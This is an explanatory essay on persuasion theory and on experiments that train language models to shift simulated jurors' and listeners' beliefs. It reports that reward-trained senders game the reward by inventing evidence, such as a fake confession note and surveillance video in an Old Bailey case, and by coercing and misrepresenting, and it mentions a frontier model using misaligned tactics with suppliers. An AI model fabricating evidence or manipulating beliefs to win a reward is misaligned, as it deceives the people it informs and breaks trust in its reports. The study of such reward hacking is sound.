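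This reasoning is usually called unravelling. Suppose a prosecutor holds a file that is strong, middling or weak, each equally likely, and that a juror who read it would put the probability of guilt at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. If prosecutors never showed their files, the juror would stay at the average, 0.5, so a prosecutor with a strong file would do better by showing it. Once prosecutors with strong files show them, a refusal means that the file is middling or weak, and the juror's belief falls to 0.3. A prosecutor with a middling file would then do better by showing it too, after which a refusal can only mean that the file is weak.

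This result is encouraging because the prosecutor wants only a high number and still reveals everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is the other standard source for it, and Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

But this requires a lot of the listener. She must be able to verify what she hears, know that there is a file, and assume the worst when she doesn't see it. Milgrom acknowledges that the model in effect lets the buyer verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". In another version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst he mentioned. The chatbot's one-sided list of reasons for Ruth to quit smoking would do her little harm if she read it this way.

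A juror that catches only some invented claims may still reward inventing them. Suppose one genuine claim has raised the credulous juror's belief to 0.25, and the prosecutor considers adding an invented one. If the juror misses the invention, the belief rises to 0.5. If the juror catches it, suppose the belief drops to 0.05. With a probability *c* of being caught, the expected belief after inventing is 0.5(1 − *c*) + 0.05*c*, which is above 0.25 when *c* is below about 0.56. On these numbers, a juror that catches half of all inventions still rewards inventing.

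### Partly shared interests

When the listener can't check anything, messages may still be informative if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. It shows that the sender in effect reports only which range the truth falls in, and that communication tends to be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

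For example, suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into stocks, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The adviser earns a commission and wants the client to invest 0.1 more than is right. Each of them has a loss equal to the square of the gap between the share invested and the share they want. The client can't trust a precise figure, because the adviser would inflate it. But the adviser can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the client then invests the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right share is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the client to invest 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. He therefore prefers 0.15 when the right share is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so he has no reason to misreport. If he wanted the client to invest 0.25 or more above the right share, the client could learn nothing from claims that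 can't be checked and carry no penalty for lying.

An outcome-only reward is much worse than a large bias. The sender wants the listener's belief to be as high as possible whatever the truth is, so if one message raised the belief more than the others, the sender would always send it. A Bayesian listener would then learn nothing from it. Cheap talk can be informative only if the reward depends partly on whether the listener ends up right.

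Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a middle case, in which the sender can lie but is penalized more for messages further from the truth. Penalizing fabrication in training is an attempt to create the same incentive.

### Reputation

A sender that deals with the same listeners repeatedly may stay honest to keep their trust. Suppose honest argument for an innocent defendant shifts the juror's belief by 0.2 and invented evidence shifts it by 0.5, so a single lie gains 0.3. Suppose also that the juror discovers the lie with probability 0.2 and then ignores the sender for the next *n* conversations, each worth 0.2 to an honest sender. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.2 × *n*, which exceeds the gain only if *n* is at least eight.

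Reputation also depends on what gets into the record. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones with a public honesty score. Admitting that a phone is faulty always raises the score, while passing off a faulty phone as good lowers it only if someone detects the lie. If the seller lies about a fraction *u* of the faulty phones, and buyers detect a fraction *γ* of the lies, the score settles around

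(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + *γu*)

A seller who lies about half the faulty phones and is caught in one lie out of five gets a score of about 0.83, although the seller's true honesty rate is 0.5.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that, in the limit where the score adjusts slowly, managing the score profits the seller only because buyers take the score at face value. If buyers know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller does best by always being honest or always being deceptive. Which is better depends on the buyers, so a reputation system doesn't guarantee honesty even when buyers understand it well.

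Here is how the three mechanisms fare when a sender has one conversation with a frozen model:

| Mechanism | What it needs | One-off conversation with a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | The listener can verify claims, notices missing evidence and assumes the worst about it | Fails if the listener can't see the record or look things up. Suspicion of gaps depends on its earlier training |
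| Shared interests | The sender gains when the listener ends up right | Fails under an outcome-only reward |
| Reputation | The listener remembers past lies, detects enough of them, and will deal with the sender again | Mostly fails, though the listener may notice contradictions within the conversation |

Only the first looks easy to fix without changing the reward, because the listener can be given the evidence. Reputation is harder to fix because the sender may be trained over thousands of conversations, but the listener starts each one with no memory of the last.

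### Rewarding movement in either direction

A developer could also stop assigning the sender a side and instead reward it for moving the listener's belief in any direction. This works surprisingly well when the listener is Bayesian.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of squared changes in belief. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current belief, so uncertainty is highest when π is 0.5 and zero when the listener is certain either way. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the source of the information.

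The proof takes a couple of lines. For one step, from π₀ to π₁, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(π₁ − π₀)² − [π₀(1 − π₀) − π₁(1 − π₁)] = (2π₀ − 1)(π₀ − π₁)

The first factor on the right is already fixed when the new information arrives. The second averages zero because a Bayesian's expected next belief equals their current belief, so the product of the two also averages zero. This is true at every later step, so the sum averages zero too.

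For instance, someone watching two fair coin flips starts with a belief of 0.25 that both will land heads. If the first is tails, the belief drops to 0, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

Applied to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, the squared measure favours disclosure:

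| Prosecutor's strategy | Average belief shift | Convictions | Average squared movement | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 70% |
| Selective investigation | 0 | 60% | 0.06 | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 30% | 0.21 | 100% |

Because the reward squares each change in belief, its expected total depends only on how much the listener learns by the end. If it added up the absolute sizes of the changes instead, a sender could earn more from the same evidence by releasing it in tiny pieces that nudged the belief up and down. Augenblick and Rabin note that a Bayesian's total movement on that measure can be arbitrarily large.

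None of this holds if the listener is inconsistent. For example, a listener's belief in guilt might go to 0.7 whenever it hears an argument for guilt and back to 0.3 whenever it hears one for innocence, even if it has heard the same arguments before. Each swing earns 0.16, so ten swings earn 1.6 and leave the listener where it started. Proving the truth from 0.3 earns only 0.21 on average, so the best strategy is to keep alternating between the two sides for as long as the conversation lasts. A reward for belief shift would be zero after those ten swings, because they cancel.

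Real listeners are inconsistent to some degree. Augenblick and Rabin found that the beliefs of more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty would justify. Neglecting one's prior belief and overreacting to new information are common biases that produce such excess movement. Clinging to the prior and underreacting tend to produce too little.

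Developers could also use the identity to check a listener model before training a sender against it, since a large excess of movement would be a warning sign. If the listener starts at 0.5, the check can't detect a problem in how it reacts to its first message, because the factor 2π₀ − 1 is zero and no reaction creates an excess. Developers who start their listeners at 0.5 to make them neutral would have to look at the later steps.

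Rewarding the reduction in uncertainty directly would stop the listener's belief from swinging, but a listener can also become certain of something false. The credulous juror's uncertainty falls from 0.09 to about 0.01 as it hears the six invented claims. Penalising that requires comparing the listener's belief with the truth, as proper scoring rules do.

### Influence among agents that learn

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tests a direction-free reward on simple game-playing agents. The agents collect apples in a shared world where each can gain by taking too much or leaving the work to others. At every step, an agent can also send the others a symbol, which has no meaning at first.

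The sender's influence reward compares what the listener is likely to do after the actual message with what it would be likely to do on average over the messages the sender might have sent. For each listener it is

Σ P(action | message) × log [P(action | message) / P(action)]

If a listener is equally likely to go left or right, and a message makes it 90% likely to go left, the reward is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. A message that makes it 90% likely to go right earns the same reward. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Augenblick and Rabin show that their identity also holds with this divergence in place of squared changes, if we measure uncertainty by entropy.

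Jaques and colleagues expect messages to influence a listener only if they contain useful information, because the listener is free to ignore them and training rewards its actions only for success in the game. A listener that followed useless messages would do worse and learn to stop.

The experiments broadly support this. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more as a group for most of training. In one of the two games, agents did best when influence was the only reward for sending messages. Influence rose above its own average in fewer than a tenth of time steps, which suggests that listeners were choosing when to pay attention.

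The more messages influenced an agent, the higher its own score tended to be, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that the messages were useful. This is suggestive, but they compared 100 training set-ups with different settings, and settings that produce capable agents might raise both influence and scores.

Jaques and colleagues add that honesty may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since a sender that lies then loses influence, and might not hold in one-off interactions. A frozen listener also undermines their second reason, because no bad outcome teaches it to stop following useless messages. A developer who copied the reward formula but left out the learning listener would lose much of what made influence informative.

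### Do language models behave as the theory predicts?

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, by Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You, sets up a game modelled on Bayesian persuasion. The sender argues for a claim on a controversial topic, and the listener rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7. Across 475 test cases, DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating of a small listener, Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.23 with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62.

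A Bayesian listener with sound priors shouldn't become 1.27 points more favourable on average just because someone argued for the claim. Part of the rise could happen without any irrationality. The listener chooses a rating on a coarse scale, so a sender might gain something from the steps between ratings, as the prosecutor does. The listener may also have started with too little support for claims that had good arguments. But the claims are matters of opinion with no established right answer, so nobody can say how much support would have been right.

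Cheng and You see several signs that the models follow the theory. One is that the sender gained most when the listener began with medium to high confidence in the claim, since the theory predicts the largest gains at intermediate beliefs. But the credulous juror shows much the same pattern, so we would expect it from either kind of listener. One claim moves the juror's belief by 0.15 when it starts at 0.1, by 0.25 when it starts at 0.5 and by 0.06 when it starts at 0.9.

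They also found that the larger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on, and interpreted this as the models strategically timing when they shared information. That may be right, but a sender that invents something new each round would also produce varied messages.

The listener's instructions are probably a bigger problem for the comparison. They tell it to update by Bayes' rule and warn that the sender wants to influence it, but add that the sender "still uses the information objectively". In effect, they tell the listener that the commitment assumption is true, although nothing forces the sender to comply with it.

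One sample conversation concerns whether society unreasonably stigmatises physical violence compared with other harms. The listener asks for specific data, and the sender replies with sentencing figures, a university study and a statistic about landlords. The listener can't look any of them up, and its stated view changes from "somewhat inclined to agree" to "inclined to agree".

Forty-five people checked the listener by reviewing conversations and judging whether its opinion had moved in a reasonable direction. They said yes 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third. The listener therefore usually reacts in ways people find natural, but it may not be Bayesian, because taking an uncheckable study at face value can also look reasonable.

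Listeners also differed greatly in how far they moved. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. The theory allows for such a difference if the two models began with different beliefs, but the same difference would appear if Mistral were simply more credulous.

Cheng and You then trained a smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning against the Llama listener. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also did better against listeners it hadn't trained on, rising from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the sender learned more than how to exploit one listener's quirks. It may have learned to argue better, or to exploit a weakness all three listeners share, such as trusting figures they can't check.

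## What language models learn when trained to change a simulated listener's belief

Training made Cheng and You's sender more persuasive, but their controversial topics came with no fixed body of evidence, so it is hard to tell whether its arguments got better or just bolder. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split transcripts of Old Bailey trials into separate pieces of testimony, so anyone can check a prosecutor's speech against the list of testimony.

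### Six inventions per trial

Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these trials for training and kept 100 for testing. Their senders were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about four and eight billion parameters. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which did not change during training. After 100 steps of GRPO, both senders had become far better at persuading the stubborn juror, which starts with a 0.1 probability of guilt:

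| Measure | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, 4B sender | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, 8B sender | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per trial | About 1 | More than 6 |

A shift of 0.86 raises the juror's average confidence in guilt to 0.96, so the juror ended below 0.5 in at most about 8% of trials. Its verdict is therefore no longer a good guide to how strong the case was. The senders had the same evidence before and after training, so better evidence can't explain the increase, though many of the defendants may have been guilty and some of the juror's confidence may be deserved.

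The strategy auditor that counted the fabrications was instructed to include only claims that invent something specific and checkable, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. Exaggerations, unjustified inferences and remarks about missing evidence didn't count. By this measure, the trained senders made up about two concrete facts per message over three messages.

The number of different misaligned tactics per trial rose by much less, but still by more than 25%. That measure counts each tactic once per trial, so a sender that goes from inventing one witness to inventing six gets the same score for false information. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion (telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach) increased the most.

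In one trial, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The real evidence was quite good, since a constable had watched Gutteridge unlock a back room and had found the clothes under the bed. After the first message, the juror's belief in their guilt was 0.45, and it objected that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. The trained 4B sender then invented a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell," and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither is in the evidence list, and the court's records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

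In a forgery trial, the juror's belief had already reached 0.92 when the trained 8B sender wrote its last message. The sender still added a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession under oath. It could still earn a little more reward by raising the juror's belief further.

After training, both senders also made substantially more unsupported claims in two settings they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with a few known features, such as a garage or a basement. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, using facts about what helps, such as exercise, and what doesn't, such as herbal tea. These tests are narrow because the 28 nutrition conversations all draw on the same five facts.

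### A sceptical juror that believes every exhibit

The juror's instructions probably explain part of this. Wei and colleagues warn it that the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but add that the evidence he does reveal "is always true". A juror that follows these instructions should believe the handwritten note is real, and it can't see the record to check.

The stubborn juror is also instructed to discount vague or rhetorical arguments and to stay near 0.1 unless it hears "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof of guilt". Invented evidence can meet this standard more easily than real evidence, because the sender can make it as specific as necessary. The 4B sender used false information in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one.

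The jurors' starting beliefs may explain why. A belief of 0.96 means odds of 24 to 1. The neutral juror starts at even odds, so the prosecutor has to multiply them by 24. The stubborn juror starts at 1 to 9, which requires a factor of 216. If each incriminating claim triples the odds, the neutral juror takes about three claims and the stubborn one about five. The record is the same in both trials, so a prosecutor who runs out of real evidence is further from convincing the stubborn juror than the neutral one.

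The two jurors differ in both their instructions and their starting beliefs, so the comparison can't show which matters more. But it suggests that making a simulated listener harder to persuade won't make the sender more honest if the listener doubts only how strong the evidence is and never whether it exists.

Senders could also win these trials without fabrication. One trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics brought the juror's belief to 0.82 in the Gutteridge case after two messages, without using the note or the video.

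### Simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025) had earlier found a similar but much weaker effect in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two models of about eight billion parameters write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions. A second method also trained them to predict the readers' comments.

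Another model checked the texts against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged:

| Text and problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Campaign statements, disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
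| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media posts, disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. Llama's social media posts were the exception, becoming more popular with the simulated readers while disinformation fell by up to 29%.

El and Zou describe a trade-off between competitive success and honesty, but their results show only a loose relationship between the two. Training Qwen on winning sales pitches raised its rate of misrepresentation by 57%, from about nine pitches in a thousand to fourteen. Its win rate against the untrained model rose by only 0.08 percentage points, so the extra misrepresentation helped sales little, if at all.

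The effect may be weaker than in the Old Bailey experiments because the training was lighter, with a single pass through the winning texts. El and Zou's readers were also choosing between two texts and had no instructions to require decisive proof.

### Which tactics went with larger belief shifts

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to find out what the Old Bailey reward favours. In these conversations, the two sender models argued the 100 test cases before the stubborn juror. Some prompts gave no advice about tactics, some limited the sender to one of the taxonomy's 42 tactics, and others listed all 42 but forbade the misaligned ones.

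A simple correlation between tactics and beliefs would be misleading. Suppose senders appeal to logic in nine out of ten conversations about a strong case, where the juror's belief in guilt always ends at 0.9, and in one out of ten about a weak case, where it always ends at 0.3. Appeals to logic would correlate strongly with belief in guilt even though they made no difference in either case. Wei and colleagues therefore remove the average effect of each case, and of each combination of prompt and sender, from both the juror's final belief and the record of whether a tactic appeared. They then correlate what is left. In the example, the juror's final belief always equals the case average, so the spurious correlation disappears.

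Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief. Some acceptable tactics were also positively associated with it, including logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point for judging what follows).

The adjustment makes it less likely that easy cases or persuasive prompts produced these correlations, but it can't show that the tactics changed the juror's mind. The juror's belief may also have influenced the tactics, because the sender sees the juror's probability after each message and the auditor labels the conversation as a whole. In the forgery trial, the sender learned that the juror was at 0.92 and then announced that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher". That counts as belief coercion, and the juror's final belief was very high, but most of that belief was there before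 the coercion. For fabrication, the bias may be in the opposite direction, since a sender may invent evidence because the juror is still unconvinced, as in the Gutteridge trial.

Senders also combine tactics, and the analysis doesn't adjust for the other tactics in a conversation. A sender that invents a confession, for example, will probably go on to reason from it, so the analysis may credit logical appeal with some of the confession's effect. A tactic that appears in nearly every conversation, as citing evidence may well do, can't correlate strongly with anything, however useful it is.

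A more direct test would compare the juror's average belief under the different single-tactic prompts, because the researchers choose the tactic in each one. The test would still be imperfect, since the senders don't always follow instructions about tactics.

Training greatly amplified fabrication, even though honest reasoning also went with larger belief shifts. Wei and colleagues suggest that training can favour whichever rewarded behaviours are easiest to discover and exploit. Fabrication probably also grew because a prosecutor can infer only so much from a handful of testimonies but can always invent another witness.

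### Did the senders know they were making things up?

In their recognition test, Wei and colleagues asked senders whether fabricated claims were true. They collected 100 fabrications from each sender before training, another 100 halfway through and another 100 at the end. They then asked all three versions of the sender about every claim.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, presumably because the inventions had become more blatant. But given the same claims, senders from later in training accepted more of them as true, so training also seems to have made the senders worse at recognising inventions.

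However, the test contained only fabricated claims. The same decline would appear if the sender had become more inclined to answer "true" to anything, or had learned to stand by whatever helps the prosecution. Adding real evidence and invented claims that favour the defence would help distinguish these explanations.

Answering a question about a claim is also different from writing the claim. The senders write out their reasoning before each message, and this reasoning gives a slightly different picture from their answers. In the forgery trial, the sender writes that it needs irrefutable evidence, lists a handwriting expert, a bank record and a witness who overheard the defendant, and gives each an evidence number. In an assault case, a sender writes "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its reasoning and then presents a letter that doesn't exist.

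These senders' written reasoning suggests that they work out what evidence would convince the juror and then write as if they had it. They don't seem to be planning to lie or misreading the record, so this is closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit than to either. Wei and colleagues also found that training senders to recognise fabrications almost perfectly barely changed their use of misaligned tactics, which fits this interpretation.

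### Rewarding belief change after every message

Wei and colleagues' senders receive one score at the end of the trial. Liu and colleagues instead reward the change in the listener's belief after every message, measured with the three yes/no questions described earlier. Their trained sender, another Qwen3-4B model, looks much less alarming. The listener is Qwen3-14B playing characters with hidden reasons for resisting a proposal. Some are certain they are right, some feel the proposal threatens their identity, some dislike pressure and some are torn.

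The sender's reward combines the per-message rewards with a reward for the final decision and a score from another model for the quality of its strategy. Liu and colleagues tested it on 120 new scenarios:

| Sender | Accepts | Accepts on a condition | No decision | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with no extra training | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
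| Trained on belief change only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained on decision and strategy only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on all three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The per-message reward helps partly because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts in the same group. When the sender got no reward for belief change, all four attempts received the same final reward in 21% of groups, so every advantage was zero and the sender learned nothing from those groups. The listener's belief usually takes a different path in each attempt, so rewarding its changes usually gives the attempts different rewards.

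However, the per-message reward can also change which strategy is best. Its total over a conversation is half the rise in the listener's belief from start to finish, so the sender gets a larger reward for ending with a more favourable listener, whatever the listener decides. This would add the same amount to every strategy if all conversations ended at the same belief, but the final belief varies, so the ranking of strategies can change.

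For example, suppose the listener starts at −1. A cautious strategy always gets a conditional acceptance and leaves the listener at +1. A bolder one gets a full acceptance 52% of the time and no decision 48% of the time, with an average final belief of 0.6. A full acceptance earns 3, a conditional one 1, and no decision −1. Leaving the strategy score aside, with *λ* as the weight on the belief reward, the totals are:

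| Strategy | Decision reward | Belief reward | Total at *λ* = 0 | Total at *λ* = 0.5 | Total at *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Bolder | 1.08 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.88 |

Adding the belief reward turns the bolder strategy from the better choice into the worse one. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments, where raising *λ* from 0.5 to 1 cut the best full acceptance rate from 52.5% to 30%, although the listeners ended up just as favourable on average. Asking open questions about the listener's concerns was associated with the largest belief rewards but had no clear association with acceptance. Spelling out who would do what by when was associated with the smallest belief rewards and the most acceptances.

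The sender trained with *λ* = 1 had the highest acceptance rate during training but the lowest on new scenarios, so a developer who looked only at the training results would have missed the problem.

The sender trained on all three rewards opens with a question in about 80% of conversations, then moves on to concrete plans and asks for a commitment. This resembles good salesmanship, and the listener's rules encourage it because the listener ends the conversation after two messages in a row that contain only repetition or emotional pressure.

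The rules do much less to discourage fabrication. The listener counts a concern as resolved if it is given sound reasoning or concrete evidence, but it can't check the evidence. Liu and colleagues recorded how often the sender cited figures and precedents but didn't report whether these were real, so their results can't show whether the sender was more honest than the Old Bailey prosecutors.

Some scenarios also reward hiding one's motives. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped to develop. Her strongest real argument is that the hospital could lose its trauma centre status. But the doctor resists harder at any hint of an administrative motive, so she has an incentive to hide her real reason. The three questions are whether she understands his worries, whether she is persuasive and whether he feels more open to the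 proposal, so the answers would not reveal that she had hidden it.

Liu and colleagues explain how to add a question about whether the listener feels pressured and count a "yes" against the sender, but they didn't use such a question in these experiments.

### How far to trust the jurors and the auditor

Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. But none of the conversations came from senders trained on belief shift alone, which produced the main finding. Half of the sampled senders had not yet been trained by reinforcement learning, and the other half had been trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics.

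The students also saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. They checked whether each tactic appeared, not how many claims the sender had fabricated. The auditor's instructions exclude remarks about missing evidence, but it still counted the claim that no one reported a phantom in Hammersmith as a fabrication. These problems make the exact count less certain, but they cast little doubt on the direction of the result, given examples as blatant as the surveillance video.

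The same model serves as juror and auditor, so it may miss the same distortions in both roles. Those distortions would be rewarded and go uncounted, so the true number could be higher. The risk is smaller because the auditor can see the evidence and its labels don't affect the belief-shift reward, which means the senders had no direct incentive to fool it.

The senders are also small by current standards. A 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern, but a much larger model might invent less because it argues better, or might invent claims that are harder to catch. Wei and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. The test shows that capable models can behave this way, but not that training on belief shift would make them do it more.

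The listeners are probably the biggest limitation. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* defines a listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate, so the same number measures both the listener and the persuader. A belief shift of 0.86 likewise depends on this juror as well as on the sender.

Cheng and colleagues found that the beliefs of large models rise and fall roughly as Bayes' rule requires when all the evidence is genuine, while smaller models follow it less closely. In one of the formulas that Cheng and colleagues use to imitate people's departures from the rule, the listener's new belief is

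*χ* × prior + (1 − *χ*) × Bayesian belief

where *χ* measures how firmly the listener clings to its prior. With a prior of 0.1 and a *χ* of 0.3, nothing could raise the listener's belief above 0.73. The stubborn juror's average of 0.96 implies a *χ* below 0.05, so by this measure it starts out doubtful but hardly clings to its doubts.

Developers could train senders against a wider range of listeners, but this might also make the senders more effective at shifting beliefs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, small senders trained this way shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian listeners.

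Language models and people are also persuaded by different things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements about belief change with what had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to how closely an argument matched the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A sender trained on such listeners may learn to cite experts and documents, as the Old Bailey prosecutors did, and learn less about playing on emotions. Some of what it learns may still work on people. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred product descriptions from El and Zou's trained Llama model to those from the untrained model.

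## What happens when the listeners are people

The juror in the Old Bailey experiments took invented exhibits at face value, partly because it had been told that the evidence was true. People get no such instructions, and they bring their own opinions and knowledge. Several large experiments have measured what changes their minds. In most of them, the researchers selected a model's replies or told it how to argue, rather than training it by reinforcement learning on people's beliefs. The results show which methods such training would probably reward, but they are weaker evidence of how extreme those methods would become.

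### Picking the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with a model that was trying to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group.

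The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the sender drafted 12 replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted change, a method called best-of-*k* selection. For comparison, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

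These were the effects on two open Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters:

| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest prediction | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

Using the reward model to select among drafts raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection did much less for models that companies had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that drafts from these models are more alike, so selecting among them makes less difference.

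The loss of accuracy on the open models is small. Suppose a model normally makes six factual claims in a conversation and 80% of them are accurate. Selecting for persuasion added about 1.15 claims per conversation. With accuracy down to 77.8%, the listener would hear more accurate claims (about 5.6 instead of 4.8) and also more inaccurate ones (1.6 instead of 1.2).

### Why the number of claims matters

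Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions about how to argue. The most successful was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

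Instructions that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

The AI was also less accurate in the conditions where it was more persuasive. When told to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points and contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

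Later experiments tested the role of quantity more directly by slowing a model down. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first compared AI models with people who had strong incentives to persuade, including prizes of up to £1,000. These people included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

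| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at roughly 50 words per message and one message every 90 seconds. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Writing less also means giving fewer explanations and answering fewer objections, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

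Listeners were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Did the inaccurate claims do the persuading?

Two results from the 2025 experiments suggest that inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but its persuasiveness fell by a non-significant 0.73 points. They also compared all the conditions, adjusting for the total number of claims, and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

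The first test is weaker than it sounds because the instruction barely changed what the model did. In a conversation with ten claims, an increase of 2.51 percentage points changes only about 0.25 claims from accurate to inaccurate. Even if an inaccurate claim added twice the 0.30 points that an accurate one adds, persuasion would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The reported result implies a standard error of about half a point, so the test could not have detected such a difference.

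The comparison across conditions is better evidence, and the 2026 experiments had a similar result, with accurate and inaccurate claims about equally associated with persuasion. In those experiments, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This would be surprising if listeners discounted inaccurate claims.

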